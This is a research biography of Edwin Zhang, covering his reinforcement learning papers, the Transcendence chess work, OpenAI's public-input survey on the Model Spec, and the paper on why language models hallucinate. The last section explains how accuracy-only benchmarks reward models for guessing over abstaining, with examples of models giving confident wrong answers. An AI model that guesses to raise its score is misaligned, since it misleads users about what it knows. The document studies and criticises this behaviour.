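# Edwin Zhang: machine learning research at Harvard and OpenAI, and the founding of Isara

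## Education and reinforcement learning research before Harvard, 2019 to 2023

Edwin (Eddie) Zhang is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Isara, a San Francisco company building software that coordinates thousands of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own. Zhang studied computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, earning a bachelor's degree between 2019 and 2022 and a master's in June 2023. He started a PhD at Harvard that September and joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in July 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*, Zhang left OpenAI in June 2025 to start Isara with Henry Gasztowtt, a computer science student at Oxford. Gasztowtt's college, Christ Church, also gives 2025 as the founding year. Zhang's two best-known papers are about how a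 model can outperform the experts who trained it, and why language models hallucinate, or confidently make plausible but false statements.

Much of the early record comes from a copy of Zhang's home page hosted on another domain. The copy is out of date. It still lists OpenAI as the current employer and has no entry for Isara. There is independent support for the degrees. UC Santa Barbara's article *UCSB's GauchoAI Team Takes Second Place in Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge* (2023) dates the completion of Zhang's master's to June 2023 and the move to Harvard to that fall. William Wang, a Santa Barbara professor who works on language processing, co-wrote both of Zhang's main papers from these years and chaired the master's thesis committee.

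Two research posts are less well documented. The home page lists an internship at Meta from July to September 2022, where Edwin Zhang began a project with the researcher Amy Zhang. It also lists a visiting post at the MIT-IBM Watson AI lab from December 2022 to May 2023, working with Chuang Gan on problems that take very many steps, such as finding diamonds in Minecraft. Amy Zhang is the last author of the paper that came out of the Meta project, whose first version appeared in October 2022, and Edwin Zhang thanks an "Amy" and a "Chuang" in the acknowledgements of the master's thesis. These details are consistent with the home page but don't prove the job titles or dates.

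Zhang also took part in two competitions for agents that follow instructions. According to his home page, he placed third out of 19 in IGLU, a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS conference in which agents built block structures from written directions. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the contest, lists Zhang as a co-author and ranks a "Team Chuang" third among 15 active teams in the building task. The team scored 0.156 on the main measure, against 0.150 for the organisers' starting system and 0.254 for the winner, but it won a research prize for its unusual design. The UC Santa Barbara team came second in Amazon's SimBot contest, and the university names Zhang among those who helped in the early stages.

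### Improving on recorded behaviour with a formula

Nearly all of this work is in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The system usually learns by trial and error, but errors can be expensive or dangerous when the system is a robot or a car. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Imitation learning also uses recordings, but it trains a model to reproduce experts' choices without using rewards.

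*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness of the offline approach and appeared at the ICML conference in 2023. Jiachen Li, then a fellow student at Santa Barbara, is the first author, and a note credits Li and Zhang with equal contributions.

The weakness comes from how an offline system evaluates actions. It learns a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The recordings cover only some of the possible actions, so the system has to extrapolate for the rest, and some of those estimates are far too high. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick these overestimated actions, and there are no new trials to correct the errors. The policy therefore has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, where the estimates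 are based on data.

Researchers commonly build this in as a penalty. They use gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments, to look for the policy that maximises the estimated value minus some multiple of its distance from the recorded behaviour. The result can depend on when the adjustments stop and on the random numbers used at the start, and in offline work there is no easy way to check which version is the good one.

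Li, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the restriction makes the problem easier. If the new action must lie near the recorded one, the shape of $Q$ matters only over a short distance, and over a short distance a smooth curve is nearly a straight line. They replaced $Q$ with its first-order Taylor approximation, which keeps only the slope at the recorded action. Suppose the recorded actions in a given situation follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean $\mu_\beta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\beta$, and let $g$ be the slope of $Q$ at that mean. The best permitted action is then

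$$\mu = \mu_\beta + \sqrt{2\log\tau}\;\frac{\Sigma_\beta\, g}{\sqrt{g^{T}\Sigma_\beta\, g}}$$

The number $\tau$ limits how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour. The new action must be at least $1/\tau$ times as likely under that behaviour as the average action. With $\tau = 1$, the policy copies the average. When the action is a single number, a $\tau$ of about 1.65 moves it one standard deviation from the average, in whichever direction raises the estimated value. The improved policy needs no training. Only the Q-function and a model of the recorded behaviour have to be learned, and the behaviour model uses ordinary supervised learning, which is much more stable.

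Real recordings often mix good and mediocre operators, and a single bell curve can describe such data badly, so the full method blends several curves. No simple formula solves the exact problem with this blend, so the researchers derived formulas for two stricter versions, one that keeps clusters of behaviour separate and one that merges them. The system computes an action from each and takes the one with the higher estimated value.

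They tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running machines, it scored 757.0 in total, against 716.0 for the best rival. The new method led on four of the nine, and it used a special value of $\tau$ on one of them. With the same value on every dataset, its total falls to 725.8, though the rival's 716.0 came from tuning for each dataset separately. The fairest comparison in the paper gives every method the same Q-function, the same description of the behaviour and one setting for all nine datasets. In that comparison, the gradient-descent alternative scored about 671, with a spread between runs almost three times as large as the new method's. Replacing the blend of curves with a single curve lowered the new method's score by 37 points.

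A version that repeats the improvement step scored 400.0 on AntMaze, against 378.0 for the best earlier method. AntMaze is a set of six harder tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The version led on five of the six tasks, but the reported spread on the total was 52, so the overall lead is not firm. Li and colleagues say the main limitation is that the formula relies on the slope of the Q-function, so a poor Q-function moves the policy in the wrong direction.

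### Planning from an instruction

The project that began at Meta used two other kinds of model, language models and diffusion models, to control robots. A language model learns from large amounts of text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words, and can turn a sentence into a list of numbers that other programs can use. A diffusion model generates data by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, as image generators such as Stable Diffusion do.

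Many earlier systems had a language model break an instruction into skills from a fixed list, such as "walk to the kitchen", which limited the robot to those skills. Other systems, beginning with Diffuser, used diffusion to generate a whole sequence of movements at once. Diffuser did well when a few numbers described the situation. With camera images, this approach amounts to generating a video of the task, which is slow and gets small details wrong. A robot arm that misjudges a block's position will miss it.

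Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Control Diffusion*, split the job between two levels. The paper, later accepted at the ICLR conference in 2024, describes a system that works as follows:

1. The low-level policy comes first. It sees the current camera image and an image from a little later in the same recording, and learns to reproduce the action that led from one towards the other. For this part the researchers took an existing model, HULC.
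2. Inside that policy sits an encoder that compresses each image to 32 numbers. Because it was trained to help choose actions, it tends to keep what matters for control and drop the rest. The researchers freeze it at this point.
3. They run the low-level policy to collect fresh examples, compress the images, and keep only every few steps. Each example becomes a short list of intermediate goals, paired with an instruction such as "slide right the red block".
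4. The high-level diffusion model learns to recover these lists after noise has been added, with the instruction as a guide. A language model with 11 billion parameters supplies the numerical form of the instruction.
5. In use, the diffusion model starts from noise and produces a list of goals. The low-level policy acts towards the first one for a set number of steps, and then the diffusion model plans again from the new situation.

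The third step needs new runs in the simulator, so the method is not strictly offline. It also uses no rewards and relies on the assumption that the recorded behaviour is expert, which turns the problem into imitation learning.

The main test was CALVIN, which simulates a robot arm at a table with blocks, a drawer and a slider. It has 34 tasks, and the robot gets up to five instructions in a row. The results table gives success rates in percent, the average number of tasks completed in a row, and how long the model takes to compute its output.

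| Model | One task | Five in a row | Average completed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Control Diffusion | 88.7 | 32.2 | 2.88 | 0.336 |
| SPIL (earlier best) | 84.6 | 28.6 | 2.67 | 0.005 |
| HULC | 82.6 | 26.5 | 2.57 | 0.005 |
| Diffuser, small encoder | 47.3 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Diffuser, Stable Diffusion encoder | 37.4 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 5.02 |

The system's lead is clear on single tasks, but on five in a row it is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. To check that diffusion was responsible, Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler networks in place of the planner. These averaged 2.60 and 2.36 tasks, about the same as HULC alone or slightly worse. On five tasks held out of training, the system succeeded 61 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent for the better Diffuser variant. These tasks recombined familiar colours, objects and verbs, so the result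 shows modest generalisation.

The claim about speed holds only among diffusion planners. Language Control Diffusion ran 3.3 to 15 times faster than the two versions of Diffuser, but more than 60 times slower than HULC, which needs only one pass through its network. Training took 95.3 hours including the low-level policy, longer than for any other system in the comparison. The planner alone took 13.3 hours.

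Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The most common tasks in the CALVIN test are easy ones, such as opening the drawer, which raises every method's scores. The paper also proves that planning in the compressed space loses little performance if the low-level policy imitates the experts closely and small changes in an action have only small effects. However, the proof assumes expert data, which CALVIN does not provide, and leaves out the design of the diffusion model.

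Later work has tried a single model in place of the planner and policy. For example, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a model for text and images that was adapted to control robots, games and computer interfaces. Its training combined a large body of recorded experience with live practice in simulators.

### The master's thesis

Both papers became chapters of Zhang's master's thesis, *Towards Generalist Agents through Scaling Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where they form part of an argument about general AI. Zhang argues that because human intelligence is limited, one way to make progress on problems such as climate change, war and cancer is to build a system more intelligent than people. He defines intelligence as the capacity to accomplish a set objective, with harder objectives requiring more of it.

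Zhang then introduces the "Computability Hypothesis", that almost all problems of practical significance are computable. Any computable problem can become a reinforcement learning problem if the system earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Zhang concludes from this that "solving RL is solving intelligence", and that building practical general AI means solving the hardest reinforcement learning problem. Zhang would measure a problem's difficulty by the time and memory that the best possible learning algorithm needs for it.

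This is a tidy way to frame the field, but somebody still has to recognise a correct solution before giving the reward, and for war or economic inequality that is much of the difficulty. The thesis's background chapter contains a small counterexample. "Pour the milk" and "pour the milk after five o'clock" are different instructions, yet no reward function can distinguish them if the system's representation of the world does not include the time. A person can add a clock, but has to know in advance what the representation should include. Zhang leaves a numerical measure of difficulty to future work.

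Zhang based the practical half of his argument on language models. He attributed their success to larger models, more data and the transformer, a network design that processes a whole sequence in parallel. Offline reinforcement learning seemed the branch most likely to achieve similar success, because it can also learn from large existing datasets. The closed-form method was meant to make that learning stable enough to scale, and the two-level planner was meant to extend it to longer tasks and to images.

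In *Pre-training generalist agents using offline reinforcement learning* (February 2023), Kumar and Levine also proposed that large models trained with offline reinforcement learning could serve as a general starting point for control, as BERT and GPT-3 had for language. The problem was still open in 2025. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, presented at ICLR that year, described one agent trained on several Atari games. The work was motivated by the criticism that earlier attempts to scale offline learning either relied heavily on expert recordings or struggled with unfamiliar tasks.

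## Harvard and the study of models that outperform their trainers, 2023 to 2025

At Harvard, Zhang joined the research group of the computer scientist Milind Tambe, whose recent students had mostly applied AI to public health and conservation. Tambe's CV, hosted by Harvard, lists "Eddie Zhang" among the group's PhD students from September 2023. dblp also lists a paper that Zhang wrote with Tambe, Yunfan Zhao and five others. Zhang's home page gives the subject of study as "reinforcement learning for social good".

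The home page also lists a Harvard AI Safety Technical Fellowship for 2023, which was probably a reading group, not a research post. *Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a page from the Harvard student group HAIST, describes weekly two-hour meetings and three rounds of the programme that year. A later round ran for eight weeks and covered topics such as learning from human feedback, according to AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*.

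Zhang mentored several younger researchers in these years, including Vincent Zhu and Matthew Ho. He was last author on *Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the only paper on his account at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The team trained a small model to sample computer-checkable proofs in proportion to a reward, and found that ordinary training on known proofs did as well or better.

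Sources disagree about whether Zhang finished the doctorate. Zhang's home page says "on leave", while Shopifreaks' *Isara raises $94M at $650M valuation backed by OpenAI* (2026) says that Zhang completed it. The home page is the stronger source because it is Zhang's own account and lists work from 2025, so it still described the degree as unfinished about two years after the start. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter that summarises other people's news. It gives no date for the degree and puts the founding of Isara a year too early. Republic World's *What Is Isara?* (2026), published a day before the Shopifreaks item, calls Zhang a PhD candidate. Zhang may have received the degree since the home page was written, but there is no good evidence of this.

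### Why imitation alone cannot beat the best expert

The closed-form method from Santa Barbara used estimated rewards to improve on recorded behaviour. Zhang's main paper from Harvard, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is about whether a model can improve on its data by imitation alone, without rewards. The title refers to a model scoring higher than every expert whose data trained it. The co-authors include Tambe, Naomi Saphra, Sham Kakade and Eran Malach. The team presented the work as a poster at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024.

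The idea came from Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate human players. In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the paper, Zhang and Malach (2024) recall that one version of Maia learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200, yet consistently played at about 1500.

The formal definition starts with $k$ experts. In chess, an input $x$ is the game so far and an output $y$ is the next move. Expert $i$ chooses move $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A reward function scores each move, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns over a set of test positions. Every expert contributes equally to the data, so the data follow the average of the experts:

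$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

If $\hat f$ is the model that best fits these data, transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is $\bar f$ itself. Its score is then easy to work out, because the average reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

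Sampling from this model amounts to picking a player at random and making that player's move. The model's expected score is therefore an average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. So a perfect imitator never outperforms its best expert in this setting, however many experts it learns from.

### How low temperature produces a vote

Temperature is a setting for sampling from a model. The lower it is, the more often the model picks the likeliest option. In ordinary practice, sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the likeliest option takes all the probability. (The formula in the paper is slightly different but has the same limit, which is all the proofs need.)

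The model has learned the average of the experts, so its most likely move is the one with the most support among them. At near-zero temperature, the model almost always plays that move, as if the experts had voted on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence exactly when moves chosen this way yield a higher average reward than the best expert's.

Suppose three players face a position with one good move and three tempting blunders. The table shows the move probabilities, in percent, that a model learns from the players.

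| The three players | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C | Choice near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, different blunders | 60 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | Good move |
| Right 40% of the time, different blunders | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Good move |
| Right 60% of the time, same blunder | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Good move |
| Right 40% of the time, same blunder | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | Blunder A |

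In the first row, the model at temperature 1 finds the good move 60 percent of the time, as each player does. At a temperature of 0.5 it finds it 87 percent of the time, and near zero it always does. In the second row, each player goes wrong more often than not. The vote still picks the good move, because the errors are scattered and no single blunder gets more than 20 percent. In the last row, the players are exactly as good as in the second, but they all make the same blunder. Lowering the temperature makes the model worse than any of them, because near zero it plays that blunder every time.

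The third row shows that a shared blunder does no harm as long as the good move remains more popular. When each player is right 60 percent of the time, the model could even learn from just one of them and outperform that player by always choosing the player's most common move. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a single expert who plays perfectly apart from random slips.

They also cover specialists. Suppose ten experts are each perfect in one type of position and random in the other nine, with 20 legal moves to choose from. In any position, one expert knows the answer and nine guess. The right move gets 14.5 percent of the probability and each wrong one gets 4.5 percent, so the right move wins every vote. This depends on the nine guessing at random, because if they shared a misconception, they would outvote the one who knew.

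### The chess experiments

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several small transformers, called ChessFormer, with 50 million parameters each, on human games from the chess site Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023, but they trained each model only on games between players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Zhang and Malach put the average player's rating at around 1500.

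The models learned to predict a game's text one character at a time. The text included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers tested each model in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. They had first rated those settings by playing them against Maia. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

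At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 stayed at about the level of its data.

The improvement came mostly from a few moments in each game. The researchers took 100 games played by the ChessFormer capped at 1000 and, for every move it made at low temperature, sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8 to just under 40 percent, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. This fits the idea that weak players mostly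 play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote among them would remove.

The proofs do not fully match this. The theory assumes that every expert has an opinion on every position, but after about move 15 nearly every game is unique. Such a position has no recorded votes to count, so the model must be generalising from similar ones. Zhang and colleagues support this with a map of the model's internal representations, in which similar positions tend to be close together. The proofs also concern single decisions from a fixed set of positions, whereas a rating depends on whole games. Finally, ChessFormer writes moves character by character, so at a low temperature it picks the most likely next character, which only approximates a vote between moves.

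### How much diversity explains

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were not diverse enough. They reason that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players' errors more often come from gaps in knowledge that they all share, which a vote can't correct.

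To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in the same position. They sampled a million games from each dataset, kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and calculated the entropy of those moves. Entropy is high when choices spread evenly over many moves and low when most players choose the same one. Entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as they expected.

This is fairly weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that diversity is "essential". The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, since positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. More importantly, diversity and skill changed together across just three datasets. A better test would vary diversity while holding skill fixed. All three models also ended up with ratings near 1500, so a limit on how well a small network can play without the board position as input would produce the same pattern.

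Two smaller experiments add some support. The first used an artificial task in which five experts each sorted points into ten classes using their own randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Here the researchers did control the experts' diversity directly, but they also designed the errors to be independent.

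The second used SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered more accurately at lower temperatures, which shows that reducing randomness helps outside chess too. However, this experiment doesn't test transcendence, because it doesn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

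### Is it just an ensemble effect?

Some readers objected that "transcendence" is a grand name for something ordinary. An ensemble of imperfect predictors often beats each of its members because their errors cancel out. The statistician Francis Galton found that a crowd's combined guess at the weight of an ox was better than most individual guesses. Simple formulas fitted to experts' judgements can also outperform those experts, because a formula applies their reasoning more consistently than they do. On this view, the failure at 1500 makes the result even less interesting, since the effect disappears just as the players become good.

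The objection is right about the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe low-temperature sampling as majority voting and connect it to established ensemble methods such as bagging, which trains many models on different samples of the data and combines their answers. They add a precise account of how one model, trained only to imitate, comes to contain an ensemble without anyone building separate models or collecting votes. Their proof that temperature 1 is not enough explains why the sampling setting matters. The chess result shows that the effect can be large enough to be useful, in a model that was given no definition of good play.

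The criticism applies more strongly to the paper's presentation. The paper ends by anticipating models that "exceed human expertise across diverse applications", which is far more than a vote among mediocre chess players can support. In the same discussion, though, Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, welcomed the paper because it treats a generative model as a way to draw on many people's knowledge, not as a new mind. One reader commented below the essay that the paper was good but its title was "quite misleading", which seems about right.

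### Other ways to surpass the data

Voting can't explain how a chatbot discusses both cryptography and international law at a level few individuals could match, because most people know little about either subject and often share the same misconceptions. To address this, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang, Malach and Saphra, 2025) separates three ways a model can outperform its sources. Malach and Saphra had also worked on the chess paper.

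Skill denoising is the effect from the chess paper, in which experts make different errors and a vote removes them. In skill selection, at least one expert knows the answer, and the model learns to follow the experts who know the subject. Skill generalisation is the hardest case, because no expert knows the answer and the model has to combine what several of them know.

Selection relies on people writing more about what they understand. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60 percent. If both write equally often about both fields, an imitator at temperature 1 also scores 60 percent. But if 90 percent of the writing on each field comes from its specialist, the imitator scores 84 percent, still at temperature 1. The chess paper's proof doesn't apply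 here because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every input.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the reward that expert $a$ earns on input $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the chance that an example with that input came from $a$. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. This isn't sufficient by itself. If one expert is better at everything, mixing in the other can only lower the score.

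The researchers tested all three on a network of invented facts. The structure came from Wikidata, a public database, but a language model replaced the real names with fictional ones so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert had some true facts and, in the first two experiments, some false ones. The experts wrote short paragraphs based on these facts, and the researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

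- **Denoising:** Each expert knew a random share of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80 percent correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' own level.
- **Selection:** The researchers divided the network into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strongly experts kept to what they knew. Accuracy rose as experts kept more to their own areas. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect even when each knew just 1 percent of the network.
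- **Generalisation:** The questions required two facts from different areas, such as a person's birthplace and that place's official language. A newer model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent correctly, against 20 percent for a baseline that relied on statistical shortcuts.

The selection result depends on a fairly strong assumption that experts write much more about what they know than about what they don't, which is not always true of people online. Even at the weakest setting tested, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a fully familiar area as one from a completely unfamiliar area.

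Generalisation improved steadily as the researchers added more examples of two facts combined, up to the 80,000 available. They argue that a model can easily memorise a few such answers, but that with enough of them, learning how to link facts in general becomes simpler than memorising them. Rephrasing the single facts raised accuracy from 34 to 37 percent, while rephrasing the combined ones made no difference. Letting the model write out the intermediate step brought accuracy above 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each step. The evidence that a model can combine knowledge without writing out the steps is therefore the rise from 20 to 37 percent, in a setting where it already recalled the single facts almost perfectly.

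With a network of invented facts, the researchers can control exactly what each expert knows, which real text does not allow. It also means the experts' errors and specialities follow rules the researchers chose. Abreu and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings and note that their three categories leave out "skill discovery".

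## Safety research at OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

Zhang's home page describes the job at OpenAI, which began in July 2024, as work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). OpenAI credits Zhang on two publications from late summer 2025, a survey of how people think its models should behave and a paper on why language models hallucinate. The Next Web says Zhang left OpenAI in June 2025, before either was published, but the hallucination paper still lists OpenAI as Zhang's affiliation.

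### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare those rules with public opinion. It lists Tyna Eloundou, Mitchell Gordon, Zhang and Sandhini Agarwal as its core contributors. Zhang's home page marks the first three names with asterisks, which usually indicate equal contributions.

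The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Every prompt came with four candidate answers, one from GPT-4o and three that the researchers generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote their own grading criteria.

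The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with those of participants about 80 percent of the time on average. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, chance would give 50 percent. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

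The team tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But reading every response becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

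OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next release of the Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. Reviewers weighed public preferences against risks the survey could not measure, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI notes that participants judged each case in isolation, for example ranking answers about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore treated the survey as advisory.

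The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so part of its 80 percent agreement with the public may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. The Model Spec is also vague enough that another model might rank the same answers differently. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. It also chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

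### The hallucination paper and Zhang's part in it

Participants broadly supported the principle that a model should admit uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models so often fail to do this. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

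The preprint appeared in September 2025. The website Live in the Future dates the *Nature* version to April 2026. The *Nature* version's title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, emphasizes the argument about testing more.

The four authors, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Zhang, are listed alphabetically, as is common in theoretical computer science, so Zhang's last place does not indicate the size of the contribution. On a personal home page, Zhang claims to have "helped propose" that evaluations should account for expressions of uncertainty, and to have "popularized" abstention, a model's declining to answer, in the later stages of training. A role in the paper's argument about testing fits with the fact that its mathematical half extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. The claim about abstention must refer to drawing attention to the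 idea, since Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had already studied penalties for wrong answers.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

A language model first learns from text, in a stage called pretraining. Zhang's chess paper had shown that a model can cancel out scattered mistakes in its sources, but this doesn't help with a fact missing from the sources, such as an obscure person's birthday.

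Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, and prove that the model will still produce some. They compare writing statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in their imagined test come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ plausible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The result is

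$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test the model gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

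The proof looks at the two ways to get the test wrong:

- **The model rates a false statement above the threshold.** It will then produce that statement with at least that probability, so the mistake appears in its output.
- **The model rates a true statement below the threshold.** If $\delta$ is small, about as much of the model's output lies below the threshold as of the training text. True statements can account for little of that output, because there are relatively few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be false.

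The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny. If a person's birthday is not in the training data, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so its test error is about one half. The formula then implies that nearly every date the model produces for such people will be wrong.

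Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20 percent of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing, and a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about that share. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, with no prompts and no option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

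This guarantee needs a lot of data. The full bound subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The correction takes about 12 percentage points off the 20 with a million examples, but only half a point with a billion.

Language models can also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably in part because models process text in chunks instead of letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

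The bound also allows a model to avoid errors if its miscalibration, $\delta$, is large. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a miscalibrated model could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training does not have to keep it small. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a model of language, but it never hallucinates. Pretraining can therefore explain how false statements arise, but not why they remain after later training.

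### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers refine a pretrained model in a stage called post-training, partly to reduce false statements. They also want good scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score an abstention lower than an answer containing false statements.

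OpenAI announced the paper in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first three columns below give OpenAI's percentages, and the last two show how the ranking depends on the scoring.

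| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. Subtracting a point for each error reverses the order and puts both models below zero, the score for answering "I don't know" to every question.

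### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how established benchmarks are scored and stating the scoring rules in each question. The code for the *Nature* version uses the term "open rubric" for this.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. A model with 60 percent confidence in its answer can expect 0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The preprint expresses the same incentive as a penalty. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 (the preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). The table shows whether a model with 60 percent confidence should answer or abstain at four thresholds.

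| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

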